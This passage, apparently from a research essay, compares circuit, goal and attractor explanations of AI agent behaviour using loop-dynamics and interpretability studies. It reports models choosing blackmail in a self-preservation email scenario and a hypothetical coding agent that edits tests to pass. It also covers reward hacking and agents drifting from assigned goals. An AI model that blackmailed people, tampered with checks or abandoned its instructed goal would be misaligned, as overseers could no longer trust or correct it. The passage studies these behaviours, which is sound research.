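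An explanation can meet even the mechanists' requirement without describing circuits. Suppose a developer models the coding agent with one variable, the number of failed repairs still visible in its context, and finds that the chance of an edit rises with that number. The variable corresponds to something real, the text that the scaffold keeps and the agent reads. If removing the old failures from the context made edits rarer, the dependence would be causal too. The developer's model would then meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement, though it includes no features or attention heads. But if the chance of an edit rose only because harder bugs produce both more failures and more edits, the model would still fit the data but wouldn't explain why the agent makes edits.

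## Attractors in loops built on language models

The number of failed repairs is a convenient variable because it is easy to count, but most of an agent loop's state is text. A language model that repeatedly rewrites a sentence will hardly ever write the same words twice, even if the meaning has stopped changing. An attractor in such a loop therefore has to be a region of similar texts, and someone has to decide which texts count as similar.

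### States made of text

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, describes the simplest loop of this kind. A prompt template P wraps an instruction around the current text a, and the model's reply becomes the next text:

aₜ₊₁ = LLM(P(aₜ))

Mathematicians usually prove that a system is stable using properties of its update rule, such as a limit on how far apart it can move two nearby states. Nobody can check these properties for a prompt and a language model, so researchers have to run the loop and observe it. They measure similarity with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) that points in a similar direction to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. The loop doesn't use these vectors, and another embedding model might give different similarities for the same texts.

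Random sampling also changes what it means to return after a disturbance, because two runs from the same text can end far apart even without any disturbance. A researcher therefore has to ask whether disturbed runs end elsewhere more often than undisturbed ones.

Some loops inside networks fit the classical definition much better. Looped language models pass their own activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites an analysis in which these activations eventually reach a fixed point for the vast majority of tokens. Researchers can check this directly because the state is already a vector, whereas an agent's loop runs through text and files.

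### Paraphrase and negation

Tacheny defines a cluster as a stretch of a run in which each text is similar to the one before and all are close to their average, with a few exceptions allowed. The average is the attractor. A loop is contractive if it eventually stays in one cluster, oscillatory if it keeps moving among a few, and exploratory if it never settles.

The experiment used deepseek-r1:8b, a small open model, and began with the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." The prompt in one loop was to make the sentence slightly more fluent while keeping its meaning, and the prompt in the other was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea. Each loop ran for 50 steps.

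When the model was instructed to paraphrase, each sentence had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.95 with the previous one, and similarity to the starting sentence levelled off near 0.75. At step 50 the model was still writing that music "has been a unifying force for centuries". When the instruction was to negate, similarity between neighbouring sentences swung between about 0.2 and 0.6, and Tacheny found no clusters. The model was the same in both cases, so the instruction must have made the difference.

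This is only weak evidence for an attractor, because the prompt told the model to preserve the meaning, and a model that simply obeyed would stay near the start. An attractor would also draw the loop back after a small disturbance, but Tacheny used one starting sentence and didn't disturb the loop. If someone had swapped in a sentence about trains at step 25, the model would presumably have gone on paraphrasing that one.

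The number of clusters also depended on how widely Tacheny drew them. The narrowest setting gave five clusters, the middle setting gave two, and the widest gave one that covered the whole run, including the first sentence. Tacheny reports that the clusters grew tighter over time at every setting, but the spreads at the narrowest setting were 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080, which do not steadily decrease.

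Other researchers have classified similar loops differently. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites a study in which repeated paraphrasing settled into a cycle of two alternating versions. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) also labels a paraphrase loop oscillatory, and labels a summarise-and-negate loop "absorbing", meaning it collapses into a narrow range of texts. The models, prompts and measurements differ, so these results don't strictly contradict Tacheny's, but they show that we can call paraphrasing contractive, or negation exploratory, only for a particular model and measure.

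### Pushing a loop out of place

Kaplanski did disturb the loops, and also separated two things that Tacheny's F combines:

Yₜ ~ P(· | Xₜ)

Xₜ₊₁ = N(Xₜ, Yₜ)

X is the text the model can read, and Y is the text it writes. N is the memory rule, which determines how Y enters the next context. An "append" rule adds Y to the end, while a "replace" rule keeps only Y. In an agent, this rule is part of the scaffold.

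In the main experiment, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, continued a text for 30 steps under the append rule. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted a passage that the same kind of loop had written late in another run, so it matched the style but could lead somewhere else. The passages were up to 400 tokens long, and later up to 3,000. Kaplanski located each run by embedding the last 4,000 characters of its context and using an algorithm to sort the vectors into 12 groups, which served as basins.

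Two undisturbed runs from the same starting text ended in different groups about 35% of the time. When one of the two runs received a 400-token injection, this rose to 67%. The injection therefore added about 32 percentage points, less than half of the 67%. Off-topic passages had little or no effect at any length, so the content of the injected text mattered, not just the interruption.

A run can end in a different group for reasons other than the injection, so Kaplanski also counted lasting escapes, in which a run changed groups at the injection and was still outside its starting group at the end. A stricter count included only runs that stayed in the group the injection had pushed them into. Kaplanski made both counts with two versions of the memory rule, one that kept only the last 12,000 characters of the context and one that kept everything.

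| Memory | Injected text | Lasting escape from the starting group | Still in the group it was pushed into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 400 tokens | 36% | 16% |
| Full history | 400 tokens | about 50% | below 50% |
| Full history | 1,500 tokens | 75–80% | 51% |
| Full history | 2,000 tokens | 75–80% | 32% |
| Full history | 3,000 tokens | 75–80% | 41% |

The difference between 36% and 75–80% reflects both the memory rule and run length, because the runs with clipped memory stopped at 400 tokens. At that length, the memory rule alone accounts for about 14 points. This gap may be somewhat larger, since a breakdown of 200 clipped runs of that length shows only 56 lasting escapes, or 28%.

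According to Kaplanski, clipping removes the injected passage within 10 to 15 steps, and the model then drifts back to what it would have written anyway. The timing is uncertain because Kaplanski gives the length of one reply as about 600 characters in one place and about 1,000 in another. At 1,000 characters, twelve replies fill the window, which leaves only two of the fourteen steps after the injection for the drift back. At 600, the fourteen replies take up 8,400 characters, so a 400-token passage of about 1,600 characters would still be in the context at the end. The experiment gives good evidence that the memory rule matters, but it doesn't establish how the rule produces its effect.

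### A cause outside the network

Both versions of the experiment used the same weights, so the model assigned the same next-token probabilities when given the same context. A complete catalogue of gpt-4o-mini's circuits would therefore be identical for the two loops, although one is easier to redirect than the other. The model has no single level of stability here, because stability depends on both the model and its memory rule.

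Under the replace rule, an extreme case, nearly every disturbed run changed groups because the injected passage became the next state. When Kaplanski showed the passage to the model for one step without saving it, the rate fell to between 12% and 32%. Someone who knew only the first result might search the network for the cause of a weakness that came mostly from the rule for overwriting text.

All of this is consistent with the chaining thesis, which includes the scaffold in the chain. An instruction to leave the tests alone can therefore restrain the coding agent only while the scaffold keeps that instruction in the context. Kaplanski points out that clipping makes a loop harder to redirect with a single injection, but also harder to correct once it has gone wrong.

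### Two copies of Claude

The best-known attractor in language models appeared when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a set task. In the Claude 4 system card of May 2025, Anthropic reported that in 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to effusive gratitude. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or near-empty messages representing silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training.

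Later accounts often overstate how common it was. Ko and Geiping say that over 90% of conversations go through the whole progression into symbolic messages, and *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, an online post, says that about 100% do. According to the system card, 90–100% of conversations turned to the subject of consciousness early on, and "most" reached the later stage.

Ko and Geiping cite a possible explanation from the writer Scott Alexander, that each copy may repeat the other's positive tone slightly more intensely. If the tone grew by 10% a turn, it would nearly double in 7 turns and be 17 times as strong after 30. This would explain how a conversation leaves ordinary topics but not why it stops at bliss, since growth at a constant rate never levels off. Perhaps it stops there because the copies can't write anything more intense after a page of spirals and a silence.

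When Anthropic let the models end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before any spiritual content appeared. This counts somewhat against the idea that bliss was their goal, because a system aiming for bliss should have stayed to reach it. The conversations may simply reach that state when neither model can end them.

To show that bliss is an attractor in the full sense, researchers would need to interrupt a blissful conversation, for example with a question about tax, and see whether it returned to bliss. The closest evidence in the system card comes from automated audits in which Claude had a specific task or role. About 13% of these also reached the blissful state within 50 turns. In one, Claude began by planning a hidden criminal network and ended with lines about a "gateless gate". Conversations can therefore reach this state from very different starting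 points, though most of these audits did not.

### Other models, other destinations

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran five similar 60-message conversations with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned each stretch of a conversation to one of six phases, the last two of which counted as bliss. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself reached those two phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The six phases came from earlier descriptions of the phenomenon, so a conversation that settled into some other stable pattern would count only as not reaching bliss.

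Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself and not the character of a particular model. Its appearance in models from four companies partly supports this, but Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed out of the attractor in the same kind of dialogue, so the model matters too. They also found that models answered harmful requests more safely after conversations that reached bliss. They are cautious about this result because the conversations that reached bliss came largely from different models than those that did not. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer.

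Ko and Geiping looked for where conversations between models end up, without specifying the destinations in advance. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final messages fell in a region of the embedding space separate from every other model's region. The pattern held when the speakers had neutral roles, and repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places. However, reaching these regions after 20 turns doesn't show that the conversations would have stayed there.

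They then paired different models. Let s be the model's usual endpoint when it debates itself, p its partner's usual endpoint, and m the place where the model ends up in their joint debate. The pull towards the partner is

α = (m − s) · (p − s) / ‖p − s‖²

which is 0 if the model doesn't move towards its partner and 1 if it moves the whole way. Averaged over partners, α was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Haiku's partners also picked up one of its habits, commenting on the conversation itself. Each model is part of the other's environment, so we can't work out where GPT-4.1 nano will end up from its own circuits alone.

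### Does an agent drift or settle?

Agents with a task can also change over a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails and news articles that pressured it to pursue the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. The researchers measured goal drift as the drop in the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

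With a prompt that simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt reduced drift in every case. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. The scores are biased slightly upward because the researchers counted a run that did better than its baseline as 0 instead of giving it a negative score, so random variation alone would register as some drift.

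In another version, an agent pursued a temporary goal before returning to its main one. The longer it spent on the temporary goal, the more it drifted afterwards. Arike and colleagues link drift to a growing tendency to repeat patterns as the context gets longer. If so, an agent might keep buying oil shares mainly because its context is full of such purchases. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports tests of newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many of them drifted when researchers started them with the context of a simulation in which the goal had changed, especially if the simulation was long.

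Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that change of this kind levels off. At each turn they compared a model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a stand-in for a model that keeps to the goal. The difference, D, fluctuated within a narrow band over conversations of roughly eight to ten turns. They then fitted a line to its changes:

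Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ + noise

If b is negative, D tends to fall when high and rise when low, so it should settle around −a/b. This level was 20.4 for a Llama model with eight billion weights, or 17.6 when the researchers reminded the model of its goal during the conversation.

These two accounts don't have to conflict. Suppose a measure of drift starts at 0 and follows the rule Dₜ₊₁ = 0.8Dₜ + 2. It rises to 6.7 after five turns and 8.3 after eight, then levels off at 10. Measurements from the first five turns would show drift, while those from turn twenty onward would show an equilibrium. A stable level can still be unacceptable, as when an agent settles into putting half its money in the wrong companies.

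The fitted line is weak evidence that anything pulls the model back. Even if D varied at random around a fixed average, with no influence from one turn to the next, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and b would be about −1. The average might only reflect a permanent difference in style between the small Llama model and GPT-4.1. The reminders are stronger evidence because they are interventions. Dongre and colleagues found that reminders usually reduced D at once and that D sometimes rose again later. We would expect this if the conversation had an equilibrium that a single reminder didn't change.

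### When the measurement makes the basin

Kaplanski calls a loop "attractor-like" if it meets three of four criteria. The first is that a run's final group can be predicted from its state shortly before the end. The second is that the run revisits or stays in its regions more than expected by chance. The third is that this holds under at least two of three embedding models, and the fourth is that the runs measurably contract, return or collapse. The continuation, paraphrase and summarise-and-negate loops all qualified. But only the continuation loop passed when Kaplanski tried to predict the final group early in the run for kinds of starting text that the predictor hadn't seen.

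Even with these safeguards, the results depend on how the researcher groups the texts. With clipped memory and a 400-token injection, the share of runs that stayed in the group they had been pushed into was 16% with 12 groups, 10% with four, and 39.5% when the number of groups was set automatically. Embedding only the latest reply instead of the last 4,000 characters raised the figure for 12 groups from 16% to 27%. Kaplanski concludes there is no true rate independent of these choices.

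The length of the run also matters. In the table, the share of runs that stayed in their new group dips at 2,000 tokens. When Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, the dip shrank by 73%, to a size that chance could explain, so it may not be a feature of the landscape.

An embedding could group the coding agent's runs wrongly. A run that fixes the code and a run that edits the test may both end with a report that all tests pass, so their final texts would look alike, while two runs that edit tests in different programs might look unrelated. Kaplanski notes that researchers could instead group coding agents' runs by which files changed or which tests passed. Researchers don't need an embedding to determine whether the agent edited the test file.

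A well-defined attractor can still fail to explain anything. Saying that a conversation turned spiritual "because of the bliss attractor" adds little to the observation that such conversations usually do. The online post about the bliss state offers three explanations of it, and the name is compatible with all of them. The attractor starts to explain something when it supports a prediction that we couldn't make just from knowing how often these conversations turn spiritual, for example that a short interruption won't divert the conversation but a longer one will.

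### What circuits would add

Suppose researchers traced how Claude Opus 4 replies to a warm message about consciousness and found features for gratitude that made each reply a little more grateful than the message before it. Alexander's suggestion would then have a mechanism, and the researchers could predict that suppressing those features would keep the conversation ordinary. Ko and Geiping mention a possible starting point, the "Assistant Axis", which is a direction that Lu and colleagues found in models' activations. Models move along it during long conversations, particularly when the conversation turns to reflection on itself.

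A circuit account might also explain why passages from a similar loop redirected Kaplanski's runs while off-topic ones did not. It could show whether the later purchases by Arike and colleagues' agents come from a circuit that copies earlier purchases or from one that weighs the two goals. The agents may behave the same way in both cases, but an engineer would need a different fix for each.

As with the controller and its environment, though, the circuit for one reply doesn't determine how the conversation develops. If one model's replies are 1.3 times as warm as the messages they answer and its partner's are only 0.7 times as warm, each exchange multiplies the warmth by 0.91. The conversation would keep getting cooler even though the first model amplified warmth every time it replied.

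How much the attractor adds to a circuit account depends partly on whether the same circuit amplifies warmth in all four models that reached bliss. If the circuits differ, each circuit account would cover only one model, while the attractor account might explain all four by saying that every reply is warmer than the last and the whole conversation stays in the context. If training on similar text gave all four the same circuit, an account of that circuit would be just as general, and we could also use it to identify what to change.

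## How rival explanations of a trajectory can be tested

Once a run is over, it is easy to fit a circuit, a goal or an attractor to it, because we already know how it ended. To find out which explains the run best, we have to use each one to predict what would happen in runs that nobody has seen yet.

Researchers can test rival explanations of a trajectory by changing the agent's situation, for example by making the test file read-only, to see which explanation correctly predicts what it does. They can intervene on the run itself by suppressing a feature or deleting a message. They can also check whether an account that fits fifty runs in one repository holds for a different bug or model. If two accounts do equally well, the shorter one is better, since proportionality gives us a reason to leave out details that make no difference to the outcome.

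If each account gives probabilities, we can compare accounts at any level as Orseau and colleagues compared agents with devices, with a penalty of −ln P(what happened) for each run. Suppose a developer makes the test file read-only, and in forty of fifty runs the coding agent finds another way to get a pass. An account that gave this an 80% chance in each run has a total penalty of 40 × 0.22 + 10 × 1.61, or about 25 nats. An account that gave it 10% has a penalty of 93, and a noncommittal 50% has a penalty of 35. Scoring accounts this way penalizes vagueness, which is useful because we can stretch "it has a goal" or "it is in an attractor" to fit almost any result. We can also add a penalty for length to favor shorter accounts.

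### Would this edit change the answer?

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, judged explanations by whether they help someone predict what a model would do if its input were different. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 attempts the model put the top of the range at or near 10. When the parameters were renamed *a* and *b* and nothing else changed, it made this mistake in only one of 30 attempts. The misleading names therefore explain most of the errors.

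The researchers automated the search for such cases. They gave Gemma 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out surprising behaviours and tried roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt for each one. This produced 1,408 investigations. From these, the researchers drew claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. They removed claims with a vague mechanism, a result that didn't reproduce or an edit that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims.

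Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some versions it was also allowed up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The scores are AUCs, so guessing would give 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |
| Transcript and an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations | 0.810 |
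| Transcript and a natural-language autoencoder, a model that describes activations in words | 0.808 |

None of the tools helped. GPT-5.5 did no better with them either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, its score falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included such a link for only three of 479 true claims. Some descriptions were misleading. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. The descriptions of Gemma's activations were full of references to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

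This result is disappointing for methods that read activations, but only weak evidence against circuit explanations. None of the three tools traces a circuit, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding the causal link may require access to the weights or circuits. They also excluded steering and activation patching, because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. Their test favours careful readers of the prompt, since it includes only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can change. In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers expects internal evidence to be most useful where no clean edit exists. For example, a model may behave well because it suspects a test without saying so, and it is hard to build a realistic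 scenario that removes the suspicion.

The responses were also at most 500 tokens long, and few of the prompts involved tools, so the study doesn't show how well the methods would work on a long trajectory. But researchers can make the same comparison on long trajectories. An account of the coding agent based on its activations should predict the agent's behaviour better than a careful reading of the log does.

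### Replacing one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the sentences that matter most in a model's written reasoning. They kept the text before a sentence S and let the model continue 100 times with S in place and 100 times without it. They ignored continuations that began with a sentence of similar meaning, and compared the final answers:

importance(S) = D[p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept)]

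D[p ‖ q] = Σ p ln(p/q)

D is zero if replacing the sentence leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, and it grows as the two distributions move apart.

The model was a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, working on ten difficult maths problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt changed the answers more than sentences that carried out calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits, so the answer is 19. Continuations became less accurate from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then much more accurate at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. When the researchers made the model answer immediately instead of letting it continue, they missed the importance of sentence 13, presumably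 because the model had not yet done the conversion.

Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to influence later ones more, although the rank correlation was only 0.22. A defender of chaining could use such a result to decide which steps to trace first.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) applied resampling to a question about goals. In the scenario, a model that manages a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. For each of four models, the researchers took 20 examples of reasoning that led to blackmail and replaced one sentence at a time, generating 100 continuations for each. Because a model can write a deleted idea again later, they also repeated the deletion until the idea stopped reappearing.

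Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", stopped reappearing after about one to four deletions. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the scale above. If the only outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, and both were equally likely, this would be a change of two to four percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

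This is good evidence that the written appeals to survival did little to cause the blackmail. It is weaker evidence that the models had no goal of surviving, because the emails about the wipe stayed in the context and a model could respond to them without stating a reason. Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment tested the goal more directly by changing when the shutdown would come and what it would mean for the model.

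Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences they wrote themselves or copied from other reasoning had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. So if someone pastes "I shouldn't edit tests" into the coding agent's reasoning and nothing changes, the result may show only that text the model would not have written has little effect on it.

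### Which step was responsible?

The same approach works for an agent's actions. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) restores the context at a chosen step, changes something and lets the agent continue many times. It can substitute a different action, tool result or model, edit the history, or sample the action again. Because only the outcomes have to be comparable, it doesn't matter that later steps soon stop matching, as they did in the web-agent study after a single changed action.

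Redrawing step five also redraws every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah's solution is to look for the last step at which a new draw still changes the outcome. Suppose the coding agent edits the test in 80% of reruns from step five and 85% of reruns from step thirty, where it originally decided to open the test file. If it edits the test in every rerun from step thirty-one, the decisive step was thirty, even though the original edit came at step thirty-one.

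Some outcomes depend on several steps together. In one of Shah's simulated examples, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. The total in the paper implies that each goes wrong 30% of the time, independently of the other. With neither step fixed, the chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If we fix one step as having gone wrong, the chance rises to 0.3, and if we fix both, it is 1. The Shapley value, a rule for dividing credit, averages what a step adds when we fix it first and when we fix it second:

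½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

The two shares add up to 0.91, the whole difference between 0.09 and 1. Shah's software estimated them at 0.44 and 0.45. If we had measured each step's contribution with the other already wrong, each share would have been 0.7, and the total would have been too high. Here too, a chain of explanations has to include how the steps combine.

Shah tested the method on simulations with known causes. The demonstrations used mock tools, since a real tool may do things that a rerun can't undo. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a similar method to repair failed runs. It replaces a step, reruns the rest, and looks for a minimal change that leads to success. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results and replays the search from there.

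Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, developed a cheaper method, which they call agentic attribution, that doesn't rerun the agent. They reveal the history to the model one component at a time, where a component is a message, a thought or a tool result, and measure how much each addition raises the probability of the final action *a*:

gain(i) = ln p(a | components 1 to i) − ln p(a | components 1 to i − 1)

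They then search the components with the largest gains for the sentences responsible. A sentence scores highly if removing it makes the action less likely, or if the action remains likely with that sentence alone. In one example, a financial assistant instructed to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had helped earn $800.

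Human annotators had also chosen the top-ranked sentence in 94% of cases. But the test covered only eight runs, which the researchers had constructed themselves, and the annotators were judging which sentences had probably influenced the agent. The score therefore measures agreement with people rather than how well the method predicts what the agent would do without the sentence. The gains also depend on the order of the history. If the coding agent sees the same error message at steps five and twenty, the first one may get most of the credit.

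*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used internal evidence to find the step that caused a failure. The researchers gave seven small open models the records of failed runs and asked which step was to blame. On the shorter records, which averaged nine steps, Qwen 2.5 7B named the right step 14.3% of the time with the best prompt, little better than guessing. A linear probe on the same model's activations identified the right step 47.6% of the time. The researchers then intervened on the attention heads that produce the answer, guiding them with signals from the heads that seemed to locate the failing step. This raised the model's accuracy to 30.2%, so the model could use at least some of the information in its answer.

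However, these activations come from the model that reads the record, not from the agents that failed. The study shows how to get better judgments from a small model, but it doesn't explain the failures by the failing agents' circuits. The probes also learned from labelled examples, so they may have picked up what this benchmark's annotators tend to mark as a mistake. Much stronger models reached 43% to 52% on the same records with only a prompt. Reading activations may help most when the model reading the record is weak, which would fit with Karvonen and colleagues finding no improvement with Claude Opus 4.8.

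Higher-level descriptions also need testing on new cases. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model check the records of 50 airline customer-service runs for several kinds of mistake. Agents that lost track of the state of the task succeeded in 37.5% of runs, compared with 73.5% for the others. On a set of web tasks, the rates were 6.7% and 5.6%, but only two of those 33 runs succeeded, so we can't tell whether the pattern holds there. We also can't tell from either set whether losing track caused the failures or was just more common on harder tasks.

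### The coding agent under four changes

To compare the circuit, goal and attractor accounts of the coding agent, we first need a specific version of each. Suppose the circuit account is that one circuit detects a mismatch between the expected and actual totals in the latest test output and makes the model write the actual total into the test file. The goal account is that the agent wants to satisfy the developer's request to "make the test pass" and tries honest repairs as long as they seem likely to work. The attractor account is that each failed repair still visible in the context makes the agent more likely to edit the test, until it does and the failures stop.

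| Change | Circuit account | Goal account | Attractor account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer makes the test file read-only | The agent keeps trying to write to the file and doesn't look for other tricks | The agent looks for another way to get a pass | Attempts to write to the file become more frequent as failures accumulate |
| A researcher suppresses the mismatch feature at step thirty-one only | The edit comes later, when the feature is active again | The edit comes later, or another trick replaces it | The edit comes a few steps later |
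| The scaffold removes old failures but keeps the request and the latest error | No change | Edits become rarer, because the agent can't see that honest repairs have failed | Edits become rarer, because fewer failures are visible |
| The developer asks for "correct rounding" instead of a passing test | No change | Edits nearly stop | Edits continue once enough failures have accumulated |

Making the file read-only is the best single test of the goal account. If the agent then adds a special case for this one invoice, which *The Verification Horizon* calls "visible-test overfitting", it has reached the same result by other means. The researchers would have to decide beforehand which tricks count. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) has a useful list for agents told to leave a test file alone, including functions that return a different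 answer each time the test calls them and code that disables the test's checks. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) makes scoring easier because no honest solution can pass its coding tasks, so any pass can be counted as cheating.

Suppressing the feature for one step is much less informative than suppressing it throughout the run, because all three accounts fit if the edit comes at step thirty-four instead. If suppressing it throughout stopped the edits and the agent did not cheat in some other way, that would favour the circuit account. If the agent cheated in some other way just as often, that would favour the goal account.

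Trimming the context separates the circuit account from the other two, but a drop in edits would fit both the goal and attractor accounts. To tell those two apart, a researcher could replace the old failures with a single line reporting that eight honest repairs have failed. The agent would still have the information it needs to give up on honest repairs, so edits should return if the goal account is right. They should stay rare if they depend on how many failures fill the context. The memory rule has to stay the same in every version because it could produce a large effect on its own.

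If the edits continue under the new request, the result is also ambiguous. It would count against a goal that the agent takes from the request, but it would fit the circuit, the attractor and a general goal of passing tests that the agent acquired in training. There is some evidence that such behaviour can continue despite instructions against it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that when models trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests, prompts that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it. Those models were still learning from rewards, though, so a finished agent may respond differently.

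Fifty runs of each version would detect only large effects. If the true rate of edits is 80%, the difference in observed rates between two sets of fifty runs has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a change of less than about 16 points could easily be due to chance.

The accounts can also be true together, since a circuit might implement the goal and the loop might still have an attractor. A bad prediction therefore counts only against the version that made it. If the agent finds another trick when the file is read-only, a defender of the chaining account can fairly add the circuits behind that trick, but the account gets longer and gains no support from the result that prompted the addition. The same applies to defending the goal account by adding a second goal. Either revised account still has to predict what the agent does in the next repository.

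### Is prediction enough?

The tests that involve interventions avoid the objection that they reward prediction without explanation. A falling barometer predicts a storm, for example, but pushing its needle down won't bring one. Macar and colleagues found a similar case when a model was deciding whether to interview job applicants. When its reasoning contained "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time. But replacing that sentence hardly changed the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it.

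Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention doesn't necessarily explain it. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change its own behaviour. On new cases it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, but its yes-or-no answers gave no reasons. A different small model did just as well after training on the same data about Qwen, so the ability doesn't seem to depend on special access to Qwen's workings.

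An explanation has to provide more than correct answers, such as a reason that people can understand and apply to other cases. But if the explanation predicts nothing new, we can't tell whether the reason is right. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations of their own behaviour. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often false. Experiments were needed to identify the false claims.

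This requirement still allows explanations of a single run whose outcome depended on chance. If we think the coding agent had a 3% chance of opening the library's documentation, we can rerun it from the same context a thousand times and check whether it opens the documentation in about thirty of those runs.
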